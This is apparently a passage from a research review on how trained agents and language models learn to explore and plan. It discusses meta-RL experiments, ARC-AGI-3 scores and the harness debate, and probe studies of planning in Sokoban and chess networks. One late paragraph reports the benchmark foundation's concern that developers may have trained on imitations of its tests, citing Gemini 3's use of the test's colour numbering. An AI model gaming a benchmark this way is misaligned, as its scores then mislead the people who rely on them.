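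The two-state world illustrates the difference. The agent starts in A, which gives no reward. With probability p, B gives +1 on every step, and otherwise it gives −1 on every step. An expert would move to a good B and stay away from a bad one. At p = 0.1, an agent that copies the expert therefore moves to B with probability 0.1 at each step until it has visited B, however many steps are left. Over 50 steps, its expected return is about 3.2, compared with 4.1 for a return-maximising agent, which goes to B at once. Over 5 steps, its expected return is about −0.24, while a return-maximising agent would stay in A and get 0.

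For the return-maximising agent, the value of taking action a after history h is

Q(h, a) = Σ_θ P(θ | h) · E[r + max_{a′} Q(h′, a′) | θ, h, a],

where r is the next reward and h′ is the history once the next percept has arrived. As in AIXI's formula, the max comes after the new percept, so an action gets credit for improving later choices. Ortega and colleagues suggest training a network to estimate these values while it acts almost at random, then slowly reducing the randomness.

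Some actions are useful even though an expert would never take them. Wang and colleagues built a task with eleven slot machines and five pulls. One of the first ten machines pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount reveals which machine pays 5. On average, the first pull pays 0.55 on the eleventh machine and 1.4 on any other.

An expert already knows which machine pays 5, so an agent that copies experts will never pull the eleventh machine to find out. It has to search the other ten, and can expect a total of only 11 even with the correct prior. Wang and colleagues' network learned to pull the eleventh machine once and then the best machine four times, for an average total of 20.55. Pulling the eleventh machine is worthwhile whenever the agent has at least two pulls.

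Conjecture's sketch of how a network might plan has the same problem. The agent imagines a few worlds it could be in, works out the best action in each, and picks the one of those actions that does best across all the worlds. It would never pick the eleventh machine, which is not the best choice in any of them. To see that machine's value, a planner would have to consider what it would do after learning the result. The return objective therefore looks more like planning than the integral does, although a network could still satisfy it with learned shortcuts.

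### Comparing trained networks with optimal agents

Researchers can check the theory's prediction on tasks small enough to solve exactly. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using ten prediction tasks, such as forecasting the tosses of a biased coin, and four tasks with two slot machines. They trained ten networks on each task and compared them with the Bayes-optimal agent over 500 episodes. Every episode lasted 20 steps.

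The networks' forecasts and their earnings on the slot machines were almost indistinguishable from optimal. Networks that started from different random weights learned to behave alike. In the examples that ran for 30 steps, ten more than in training, the networks stayed close to optimal.

Mikulik and colleagues then asked whether the networks were also doing the same computation as an optimal agent. For simple slot machines, an optimal agent only has to remember how often each machine has paid out and how often it has not. The researchers trained a second network to translate the first network's hidden state into the optimal agent's memory. When they put the optimal agent into the translated state, it generally produced the same output as the first network.

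Translating the other way worked less well, probably because the networks stored more information than they needed. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads contain the same number of heads, so an optimal predictor of a biased coin treats them as identical. A trained network may store them as two different states, and then no single translation of "two heads, one tail" can be right for both.

The similarity of the internal states is weaker evidence than it may seem. On the slot machines, even untrained networks often matched the optimal agent's memory about as well as trained ones. A large random network keeps some trace of all its inputs, and a flexible translator can extract the counts from that trace. The match in behaviour is more convincing, but it comes from tasks with two choices and 20 steps. Mikulik and colleagues say that in more complex cases the network may be unable to represent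 the optimal policy, or training may not converge to it.

### Why training can stall before exploration pays

Suppose a developer trains a policy on the two-state world with 50 steps per episode and makes B good in one episode out of ten. Trying B is then worth 4.1 on average if the policy leaves when B is bad, but −40 if it always stays.

Now take a half-trained policy that always stays in a good B, leaves a bad B for good after one step with probability c, and otherwise never leaves. For this policy, trying B is worth

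4.1c − 40(1 − c),

which is positive only if c is above about 0.91. Until the policy has nearly mastered the follow-up, training will discourage it from exploring at all.

An untrained policy that moves or stays at random is equally likely to be in A or B on the next step, wherever it is now. Visiting B therefore affects only one reward, which it lowers by 0.8 on average, so the first updates make the policy less likely to go there. Training also teaches the policy to stay in B after a reward of +1 and leave after −1, but it can learn this only by visiting B, which it does less and less often. If the visits stop before it has learned this, the policy stays in A and has no further chance to learn.

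Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found this failure in several standard meta-RL methods. They identify two conditions for it: exploring reduces immediate reward, and it increases later reward only if the agent reliably makes good use of what it finds. One test used a set of slot machines, the first of which always paid an above-average amount, but not the highest. Duan and colleagues' method earned 56 on average, while Thompson sampling earned 123. Norman and Clune report that the standard methods continue to fail in this way however long they train. One of those methods, HyperX, gives a bonus early in training for reaching unfamiliar states, but it also did poorly in the two harder domains where they tested it.

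Yet Wang and colleagues' network learned to pull the eleventh machine, which also lowers reward at first. Their task was easier in two ways: getting the information reduced expected reward by only 0.85, and the information could increase reward on the next pull. They also rewarded randomness in the policy during training and gradually removed that reward, which probably kept the network trying the machine until it had learned to use the clue. The risk of stalling therefore depends on the task and the training method. *Emergent Exploration* suggests that exploration during training can help prevent stalling, but the HyperX result shows that extra exploration is not always enough.

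### Training exploration and its follow-up separately

*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes learning to explore as a chicken-and-egg problem. A robot chef has no reason to look for ingredients until it can cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it can find them. The paper's method, DREAM, avoids this problem by giving the agent an identification number for each task during training.

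The method trains two policies. One learns to do the task and receives a code, z, that an encoder computes from the identification number. A penalty on the information in z pushes the encoder to keep what this policy needs, such as where the ingredients are, and to drop irrelevant details like the colour of the walls. The other policy learns to explore. Its reward at each step is the amount by which the step makes z easier to predict:

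log q(z | history after the step) − log q(z | history before it) − c.

Here q is a trained predictor of z, and c is a small penalty for taking time. A new task comes without an identification number, so the exploring policy goes first, the predictor estimates z from what that policy found, and the other policy acts on the estimate.

In the two-state world, z would record whether B is good. The first policy could learn to use that fact without discovering it. The second would earn its reward by visiting B, even if the first had not yet learned what to do there. Liu and colleagues prove that the two policies together reach the highest possible return if the networks are expressive enough, the exploration phase is long enough and no mistake during it is irreversible. They also prove that, in a simplified setting, DREAM needs fewer samples than the method of Duan and colleagues, by a factor that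 grows exponentially with the length of the exploration phase.

In one experiment, an agent in a three-dimensional room had to walk around a barrier and read a sign to learn which colour of object to collect. Only DREAM learned to read the sign. The methods that trained exploration together with the behaviour that followed it learned to avoid all the objects, because the agent lost a point for picking up the wrong one. In a grid-world kitchen, DREAM learned to check every fridge and came close to the best possible return, while a variant of Duan and colleagues' method scored 3.8 times lower.

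DREAM solves a slightly different problem. Liu and colleagues count only the reward from attempts after the exploration phase, so a −1 from a bad B does not lower the agent's score. A DREAM agent would visit B even when too few steps remained to make up for the loss. Norman and Clune count the reward from exploratory attempts too. They also train one policy to explore and another to exploit, but they test different numbers of exploratory attempts and choose the number that gives the highest total reward. This earned 128 on their slot machines. Both methods reward the exploring policy for gathering information or for helping the exploiting policy do better. Their success shows that networks can learn to explore well, but it is not evidence that exploration will emerge from training on total return alone.

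### Limits from memory, long horizons and narrow tasks

A policy can explore usefully only if it remembers what it found. Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks whose input covered only the last few steps, and these did much worse. Extending the input to the whole episode almost restored performance on some tasks but not on others.

How much a policy has to remember depends on the structure of the task. Twenty coin tosses can produce more than a million different sequences, but predicting the next toss requires only the number of heads, which has 21 possible values. Ortega and colleagues note that without such regularities, the number of cases a network must distinguish can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

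When the horizon is long, reinforcement learning can also fail to find the best policy a network is capable of. With 50 slot machines and 500 pulls, Duan and colleagues' network scored 439 on average, compared with 464 for an approximation of Gittins's method and 250 for random play. To find out why, they trained the same kind of network to imitate the approximation, and it matched the approximation's score, so the network was capable of the better policy.

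Duan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in small random worlds with ten states and five actions. With 10 attempts per world, their network scored 156, against 150 for the best hand-designed method they tried, but with 100 attempts it scored 1,914 against 1,974. They take this to mean that the training problem gets harder as the number of attempts grows. A longer horizon makes exploration more valuable, but it also makes a good exploring policy harder to find. A long task also won't teach much exploration if training credits each action mainly with the reward that follows soon after it.

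Finally, the policy's prior comes from the training tasks. In the two-state world with 50 steps, exploring raises expected reward only if B is good in more than 1 in 51 training episodes. If B is good less often than that, even perfect training produces a policy that stays in A, and it will still stay there if it is later moved to a world where B is good half the time.

Wang and colleagues found a milder effect of this kind with two slot machines. In some of their training sets, the two machines' chances of paying out always added up to 100%, so a pull on either one gave information about both. Networks trained on these linked machines did worse on independent ones, and networks trained on independent machines did not use the link. Training on linked machines with clearly different odds carried over to harder pairs with odds of 40% and 60%, but training on those harder pairs carried over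 poorly to the other linked tasks.

"Diverse tasks" is therefore a vague condition. A small set of tasks may require the agent to give up some reward to get information every time, even if a much larger set never does. Ortega and colleagues say that designers need to know which property of a set of tasks will produce which ability in the agent, but that they know of no adequate formal language for describing task structure in this way.

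## Experiments on learned exploration

In theory, a policy should learn to explore if its tasks contain hidden facts that stay the same for a while, if it has a memory, and if training credits early actions with later reward. Researchers can test whether each condition is necessary by removing one at a time.

### Taking the conditions away

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to read a record of past actions, observations and rewards and estimate the value of each possible next action. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. It gets no bonus for novelty, and the algorithm adds no random moves, so any exploration has to come from the estimates.

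One task was a choice among three slot machines. The other was Frozen Lake, a small grid on which the agent had to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Reaching the goal in t steps earned a reward of 1/t. The agent attempted the same task repeatedly, and after each attempt there was a 1/n chance that a new task began. Each series of attempts at one task, called a block, therefore lasted n attempts on average. Scores ran from 0, the average for random actions, to 1, the score of an oracle that already knew the task.

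| Average attempts per task | Thompson sampling, slot machines | Trained model, slot machines | Trained model, Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | −0.066 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears when tasks stop repeating, but their scores show only that it became less useful as each task was repeated fewer times. If every task lasts one attempt, the agent can't use what it learns, and even a perfect explorer would score about 0. Thompson sampling explores however many times a task repeats, yet its score falls just as steeply, so the model may have kept exploring too.

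Shortening the model's memory had a more abrupt effect. The model normally saw the last 1,024 tokens (fragments of text) of its history. On the slot machines it did at least as well with 256 tokens, scoring 0.792, and still scored 0.547 with 64, but with 32 it did no better than chance. Attempts on Frozen Lake take up more tokens, and the score there fell from 0.670 with 1,024 tokens to 0.120 with 256 and about zero with 64.

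Training normally discounted reward by a factor of 0.9 per attempt, which amounts to looking about ten attempts ahead. In the third condition, which gave surprising results, Rentschler and Roberts set the factor to 0, so that actions got credit only for reward within the same attempt. The score on Frozen Lake dropped from 0.670 to 0.408, but they saw no appreciable loss on the slot machines.

They attribute this to "pseudo-Thompson sampling". A network that predicts only immediate reward should learn each machine's average payout, and an agent that always chooses the highest average has no reason to explore. But a language model's estimates also shift with irrelevant details of its input. If they shift more when evidence is scarce, choosing the highest estimate resembles the random draws of Thompson sampling. In repeated runs on the same machines, the model's choices varied at first and then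 settled down. Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that they have no theory that establishes this mechanism.

A simpler explanation would fit the same results. If a machine's chance of paying out is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, the expected chance is 1/2 for an untried machine, 1/3 after one miss and 2/3 after one hit. An agent that maximises only the expected payout of its next pull will therefore leave a machine that misses on the first pull and try a new one, even though it places no value on information. All three machines look equal at the start, so the first choices depend on trivial details and vary from run to run. Later choices depend on the observed payouts and converge.

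An agent that ignores later pulls may settle on a machine that pays 60% of the time and never discover that its neighbour pays 90%. But it samples enough machines to do fairly well, so this kind of task is a poor test of whether exploration needs a long horizon. The eleven-machine task of Wang and colleagues is a better test, because such an agent has no reason to try the machine that only gives a clue.

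Frozen Lake is an intermediate case. The agent gets no reward until it finds the goal, so some searching is rewarded within the same attempt, which may be why the short-sighted version still scored well above chance. The rest of the score depended on credit from later attempts. A long horizon therefore seems to matter when the benefit of information comes late, though "long" here means about ten attempts at a small puzzle.

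The training data also made exploration easier to learn than usual. All of it came from uniformly random actions, so the model saw the results of every kind of action, including those it would never have chosen. In the two-state world described earlier, a policy that gathers its own data can stop visiting B before it learns how to benefit from doing so. Random data prevents this problem, but language agents in reinforcement learning usually face it. Before each test, Rentschler and Roberts also filled the model's context with a record of random actions, which could itself have made the model's choices more varied.

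Rentschler and Roberts mostly inferred exploration from reward. Their most direct evidence is a map of where the agent spent its time during ten runs on one Frozen Lake grid. They describe the early attempts as wide exploration, but in the first three attempts the agent spent 85% of its steps on the starting square and one adjacent square. They say that such high concentrations come from runs in which the agent kept walking into walls. In some runs it never found the goal, and in others it found the goal by luck and stopped looking.

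### Larger sets of tasks

Slot machines and frozen lakes are not very diverse. Two earlier projects at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested variety on a far larger scale.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which software generates the landscapes, objects and goals. DeepMind trained agents on about 700,000 different games in XLand and tested them on games they had not seen. When an agent did not know how to reach its goal, it often rearranged objects until it received reward. This helps in unfamiliar games, but it is not clear evidence of learned exploration, because an agent can keep changing things until something works without learning anything it will use later.

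*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) came closer. Its agent, AdA, faced tasks with hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. AdA had several attempts at each task and kept its memory between them. With its weights fixed, it tried out combinations in early attempts and reused the successful ones later, improving about as quickly as human players did.

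AdA adapted better when it trained on a richer set of tasks, had a larger network or had a longer memory. Having the training software choose tasks at the edge of what the agent could already do also helped. But the agent already had hidden rules to discover, a memory to store them in and training that counted reward from later attempts, and the project gives little reason to think that task variety would have been enough without these.

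### Several attempts with a language model

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar design to Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. The method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at a task and stops when one succeeds. After each failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do differently, and reads it before trying again.

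An action at step t of attempt n receives the credit

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ + γ·g⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ + γ²·g⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾ + …

Here gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the discounted reward still to come in the current attempt, and each later g is the full return of a later attempt. Jiang and colleagues normally set γ to 0.6. Suppose the first two attempts fail and the third earns a reward of 1. Ignoring discounting within attempts, actions in the second attempt get credit of 0.6 and actions in the first get 0.36, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts would give the actions in both 0.

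To make the comparison fair, Jiang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of attempts. For each task, LaMer trained on eight series of three linked attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning trained on 24 separate ones. LaMer still took about twice as long to train, because linked attempts have to run one after another. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts by LaMer and by the best of four ordinary methods. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets, and in Webshop the agent has to buy a product that fits a description.

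| Task | Training | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | Ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | Ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

After three attempts, LaMer was ahead of ordinary training by about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. The paper's abstract gives 11, 14 and 19, which swaps the figures for MineSweeper and Webshop. On those two tasks, LaMer did worse than ordinary training on the first attempt, as one would expect from an agent that gives up some early success for information.

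That sacrifice makes sense under LaMer's objective. If each MineSweeper win counts as 1, multiplied by 0.6 for every earlier attempt, LaMer scores 0.441 + 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.36 × 0.080, or about 0.60, while the ordinary agent scores about 0.54.

But LaMer might have learned to make better use of its failures without learning to seek information. Each new attempt starts from the same position, so an agent that hits a mine learns where that mine is whether or not it was exploring. LaMer trained the model to use such facts, while ordinary training never showed it a previous attempt. The results on Sokoban support this explanation. The whole board is visible, so the agent has no hidden layout to discover, yet LaMer still gained 12 points. When Jiang and colleagues kept the record of past attempts but removed the written reflections, LaMer's success on Sokoban fell to 34.8%, below the ordinary agent's.

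Jiang and colleagues also report, as evidence of exploration, that LaMer's agents followed a wider variety of action sequences than ordinary agents did. Variety alone is weak evidence, because the untrained model's sequences were the most varied and it solved at most 13% of the tasks in any of the three games. A stronger test would be to tell the agent that it has only one attempt and check whether it stops taking risks to gain information.

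Giving more weight to later attempts did not always help. Performance was best with γ around 0.9 on MineSweeper and with intermediate values such as 0.6 on Sokoban and Webshop.

The advantage carried over to harder versions of the same games. It was still 10 points on Sokoban with the most boxes tested and 5 points on MineSweeper with the most mines. Jiang and colleagues also trained agents on four kinds of household chore in ALFWorld, a text simulation, and tested them on two other kinds. Success at cooling an object and putting it away rose from 58.1% with ordinary training to 81.0% with LaMer, and success at moving two objects rose from 36.0% to 50.2%. These chores share rooms, objects and commands with the training tasks, so the agents were transferring to new goals in a familiar setting.

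### When task training reduces exploration

Ordinary training on single attempts can discourage exploration, because it doesn't reward an agent for learning something that would help on the next attempt. Training on many similar environments also stores common facts in the weights, such as where mugs are usually kept, so the agent has less to find out.

Exploration can still be useful within a single attempt. A programming agent that reads the code before changing it benefits minutes later. In a task with hundreds of steps, it can be worth using the early ones to gather information, even if the agent never encounters the environment again after the task.

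In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how training on tasks affects exploration. They placed models in three text environments without a task and asked them to discover as much as they could within 100 steps. They scored each model on the share of preset checkpoints it discovered, such as places, objects and possible uses of objects. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of them on average before reinforcement learning on tasks and 18.8% afterwards. The older Qwen2.5-7B fell from 22.2% to 12.6%, partly because it stopped sooner. In a simulated science laboratory, its average run fell from 63 steps to 7.

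This result is weaker evidence against the theory than it appears, because exploring without a task had never earned these models any reward, and an agent that explores only to increase its reward has no reason to explore when there is none to gain. When the task-trained agents failed at actual tasks, 63.4% of their actions were repeats, only 1.0% sought information, and they never recovered from an error. These failures are stronger evidence against the theory, because trying something else would have been worthwhile in many of those situations and task reward had not taught the agents to do so.

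Part of the problem may come from the worked examples that developers train agents on before reinforcement learning. *Clearing the Fog* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted how often shopping agents in Webshop looked at another page of results, went back or returned to the home page. These actions made up about 0.1% of the human experts' examples, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the examples never took them. After further training with three established methods, they still made up only 0.1% to 1% of its actions.

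People who write good examples tend to leave out the dead ends, so a model that imitates these examples learns to act without exploring first. Reinforcement learning then has little exploration to reinforce, because it can only strengthen actions the model sometimes takes.

Guan and colleagues therefore had a stronger model, GPT-4o, produce examples that included searching and backtracking, and trained the smaller model on the successful ones. In a second stage, they compared the smaller model's choices with GPT-4o's by simulating what followed from each, and trained the smaller model towards the better choice. On Webshop, where rewards run from 0 to 1, the exploratory examples did little by themselves but made the second stage much more effective. That stage raised the average reward from 0.632 to 0.721 after training on exploratory examples, but only from 0.627 to 0.657 after training on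 ordinary ones.

The resulting agent explored more on difficult shopping tasks. Average reward rose from 0.23 to 0.45 on tasks where the best earlier method had done badly, but fell from 1.00 to 0.89 on tasks where that method had scored perfectly. Part of each change would have appeared with any new agent, because Guan and colleagues sorted the tasks by the earlier method's scores. Across all tasks, average reward rose only slightly, from 0.70 to 0.72.

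Ye and colleagues rewarded exploration more directly. In one out of every six practice runs, the model got no task and earned reward for each checkpoint it discovered. This raised Qwen3-4B's average success on ordinary tasks from 73.9% to 77.2%. When the model could also explore before it learned what its task was, success rose to 79.5%. Exploring first did not help a model trained only on tasks, whose success went from 73.9% to 73.5%. In failed runs, the share of repeated actions fell to 24.9%, and the agents recovered from about a fifth of their errors.

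These methods show that small language models can learn to explore when given suitable examples or rewards, but not that exploration emerges from task reward. Not all language agents explore poorly. Ye and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, discovered 89.5% of the checkpoints without their training. An untrained Qwen3-4B's success rate rose by 8.6 points when it was given Opus 4.5's notes on what it had found, but fell by 2.2 points when it used its own notes.

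### ARC-AGI-3 and the strongest models

The most demanding public test of exploration in large models has been ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Each game has a grid of coloured cells and a few actions. The games avoid words and familiar symbols. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the actions do and how to win by trying them.

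The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores AI agents by the number of actions they take. If a person in the middle of the range of successful players finished a level in h actions and an agent finished it in a actions, the agent scores (h/a)² for that level, capped slightly above human performance. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. The test stops any agent that uses five times as many.

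Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. An agent that matches the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it needed twice as many actions on those levels, it scores 10%. Every exploratory action counts towards the total but internal reasoning does not, so an agent must work out the rules from few experiments to score highly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

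When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 0.18%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded runs of the two newer models to find what went wrong. The models often saw the evidence they needed but failed to infer the right rule from it. In one game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did, then failed the second level, which required understanding it correctly. In another, it saw within six steps that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two facts to win.

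Scores then rose within months. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on July 24 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100% on November 17.

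The harness matters so much because it controls what the model remembers. OpenAI found that the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also deleted the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Rentschler and Roberts also found that performance depended on what the model could remember when they shortened their model's context.

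ARC Prize defended a common harness as the fairest way to compare models, according to The Decoder. It has since begun to report two results. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize tested Astra with a standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and with a "Provider Adapter", which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting.

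TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase in about two months.

With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It recorded each game's rules, the positions of objects and its planned moves in a compact notation of its own. By late 2026, then, the strongest models could learn how an unfamiliar game worked by acting in it and use what they learned to play, usually in fewer actions than people. The games are small and follow fixed rules, and ARC Prize cautions that they lack the open-endedness of the real world.

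Some recent models cannot do this. In ARC Prize's results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles that show all their information at once. On ARC-AGI-3, they score 72.44% and 2.55%. Skill at reasoning about visible patterns evidently does not guarantee skill at interactive games, although the results list does not include the harness used for each score, and differences between harnesses could explain some of the gap.

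These scores don't show which part of a model's training produced the ability. Reinforcement learning on long, varied tasks may have produced it, and the models improved as developers were using more of it. But some of the ability may come from pretraining, and developers may have given the models examples of exploration or rewarded exploration directly, as Guan and Ye did with smaller models.

Developers may also have trained on imitations of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a company could generate large numbers of similar games and raise its score without improving its model at anything else. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not, with its two earlier tests. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned it. To make such training harder, the foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games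 private and designed them to differ from the public ones.

The best evidence on whether long, varied reinforcement learning causes models to explore and plan would come from training copies of one large model with and without it, then testing both in the same harness. Jiang and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with a four-billion-parameter model, changing only how training assigned credit across attempts and what information from earlier attempts was available to the model.

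## Evidence of learned planning

An agent that solves unfamiliar problems may be relying on learned reactions rather than planning. If a trained soup robot turns left as it enters a new kitchen, it may have compared where left and right would lead, or it may turn left whenever there is a window on the right because that usually worked in training. In most kitchens, both methods would work equally well.

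### Telling a plan from a stored reaction

Extra thinking time partly distinguishes a robot that plans from one that relies on stored reactions, because only the planner can use the time to extend or repair its plan. But a network with memory might also improve without planning, because it needs several steps to take in the scene.

Probes give more direct evidence, but predicting an agent's later moves from its internal activity is not enough to show that it plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its outputs far in advance, even though the model needs no plan to produce them.

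Bush and colleagues used a stronger test, in which they changed an agent's apparent plan and watched how it behaved. However, an agent might also follow an internal route that it had never evaluated.

### Sokoban

Most of this work uses Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with four boxes and four targets in a small walled grid. The player can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. Solving a level is therefore some evidence that the agent looks ahead.

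Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 900,000 Sokoban levels with model-free reinforcement learning. The network runs its three layers three times before each move, and its memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for I2A, an agent designed to simulate possible futures. The network was trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

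To test the effect of thinking time, Guez and colleagues made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, did not improve.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a copy of the network and probed its internal activations. For each square, their best probe estimated which way a box there would next move. It predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

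They then altered the network's activity so that the probe read a different direction, and the box went the new way in 49% of cases. Many of the failures involved pushes that would obviously have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the success rate rose to 82.5%. A second probe predicted the player's own steps fairly well, but altering what it read changed the player's steps only 7% of the time, so much of what it picked up evidently did not affect the agent's behaviour.

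The same study found a likely reason why thinking time helps. The agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level, touching nothing, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. Its plan improves faster during these circles than at comparable moments in other levels. Forcing the agent to think for six steps before its first move removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers trained networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking, the networks stood still more often, but the total number of wasted steps stayed roughly constant. The agent had learned to give up points for time to think, which resembles learned exploration, except that the agent gains from its own computation and learns nothing new about the board.

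Bush and colleagues, working at about the same time, built levels with a short route and a long one, for the player in some levels and for a box in others. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added patterns to its internal activity that marked the short route as unused and directed the first step along the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The table shows the success rate for each layer of the network they altered, with random patterns of similar strength for comparison.

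| Route changed | Patterns used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | Learned by probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's | Random | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's | Learned by probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's | Random | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random patterns worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route can push the agent off it. The learned patterns still worked far more often, especially in the last layer. Bush and colleagues also examined the network every million steps early in training. It began to benefit reliably from thinking time only once probes could decode its plans well.

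These hand-made levels were easy, but Taufeeque and colleagues tested 24,000 moments from difficult levels, so the two studies support each other. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans was weaker. Bush and colleagues showed examples in which the agent planned a blocked route, abandoned it and planned a longer one, but such examples can be interpreted in other ways.

### How the network builds a plan

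In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filled much of that gap by working out what the network's weights do. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers the size of the board. In 59 of them, the numbers mark paths. For instance, a high value on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

The network starts short paths at the boxes and targets, then extends them a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they join. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it so another path can replace it. If two paths lead the same box in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

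When the researchers wiped what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To check whether the larger drop came only from wiping more channels, they also wiped 37 path channels chosen at random, which reduced it by 41.3%.

This revises the conclusion of the 2024 study, which held, with low confidence, that the network does not search, meaning produce several plans, evaluate what each would lead to and select the best. That study found no sign that the network stored a value for each plan. It also found that the thinking time the network needed on a level did not match the amount of work the level took A*, a standard search algorithm. The later study found competition between pieces of path, in which the network removes bad pieces and keeps strong ones. That meets a reasonable definition of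 planning and is close to search, although the network never lists complete plans and scores them one by one.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a separate search procedure. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. On its own, the network processes a position once and proposes a move. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because these were the most likely to require looking ahead.

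In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move. Jenner and colleagues asked whether the network's choice of the knight move depended on information about the rook move.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a second position with a small change, such as an added piece, that altered the best move. They ran the network on both positions, copied its activity for a single square from the second run into the first, and measured how far its confidence in the right move fell. Copying the square where the third move would land had a large effect, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The square that differed between the positions and the square where the first move landed were bound to matter. Among the other 61 squares, even the most influential had, on average, less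 than a third of the effect of the third move's square, measured in log odds.

A probe also predicted with 92% accuracy the square where the third move would land, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. Together with the copying experiment, this is good evidence that the network looked ahead in these puzzles.

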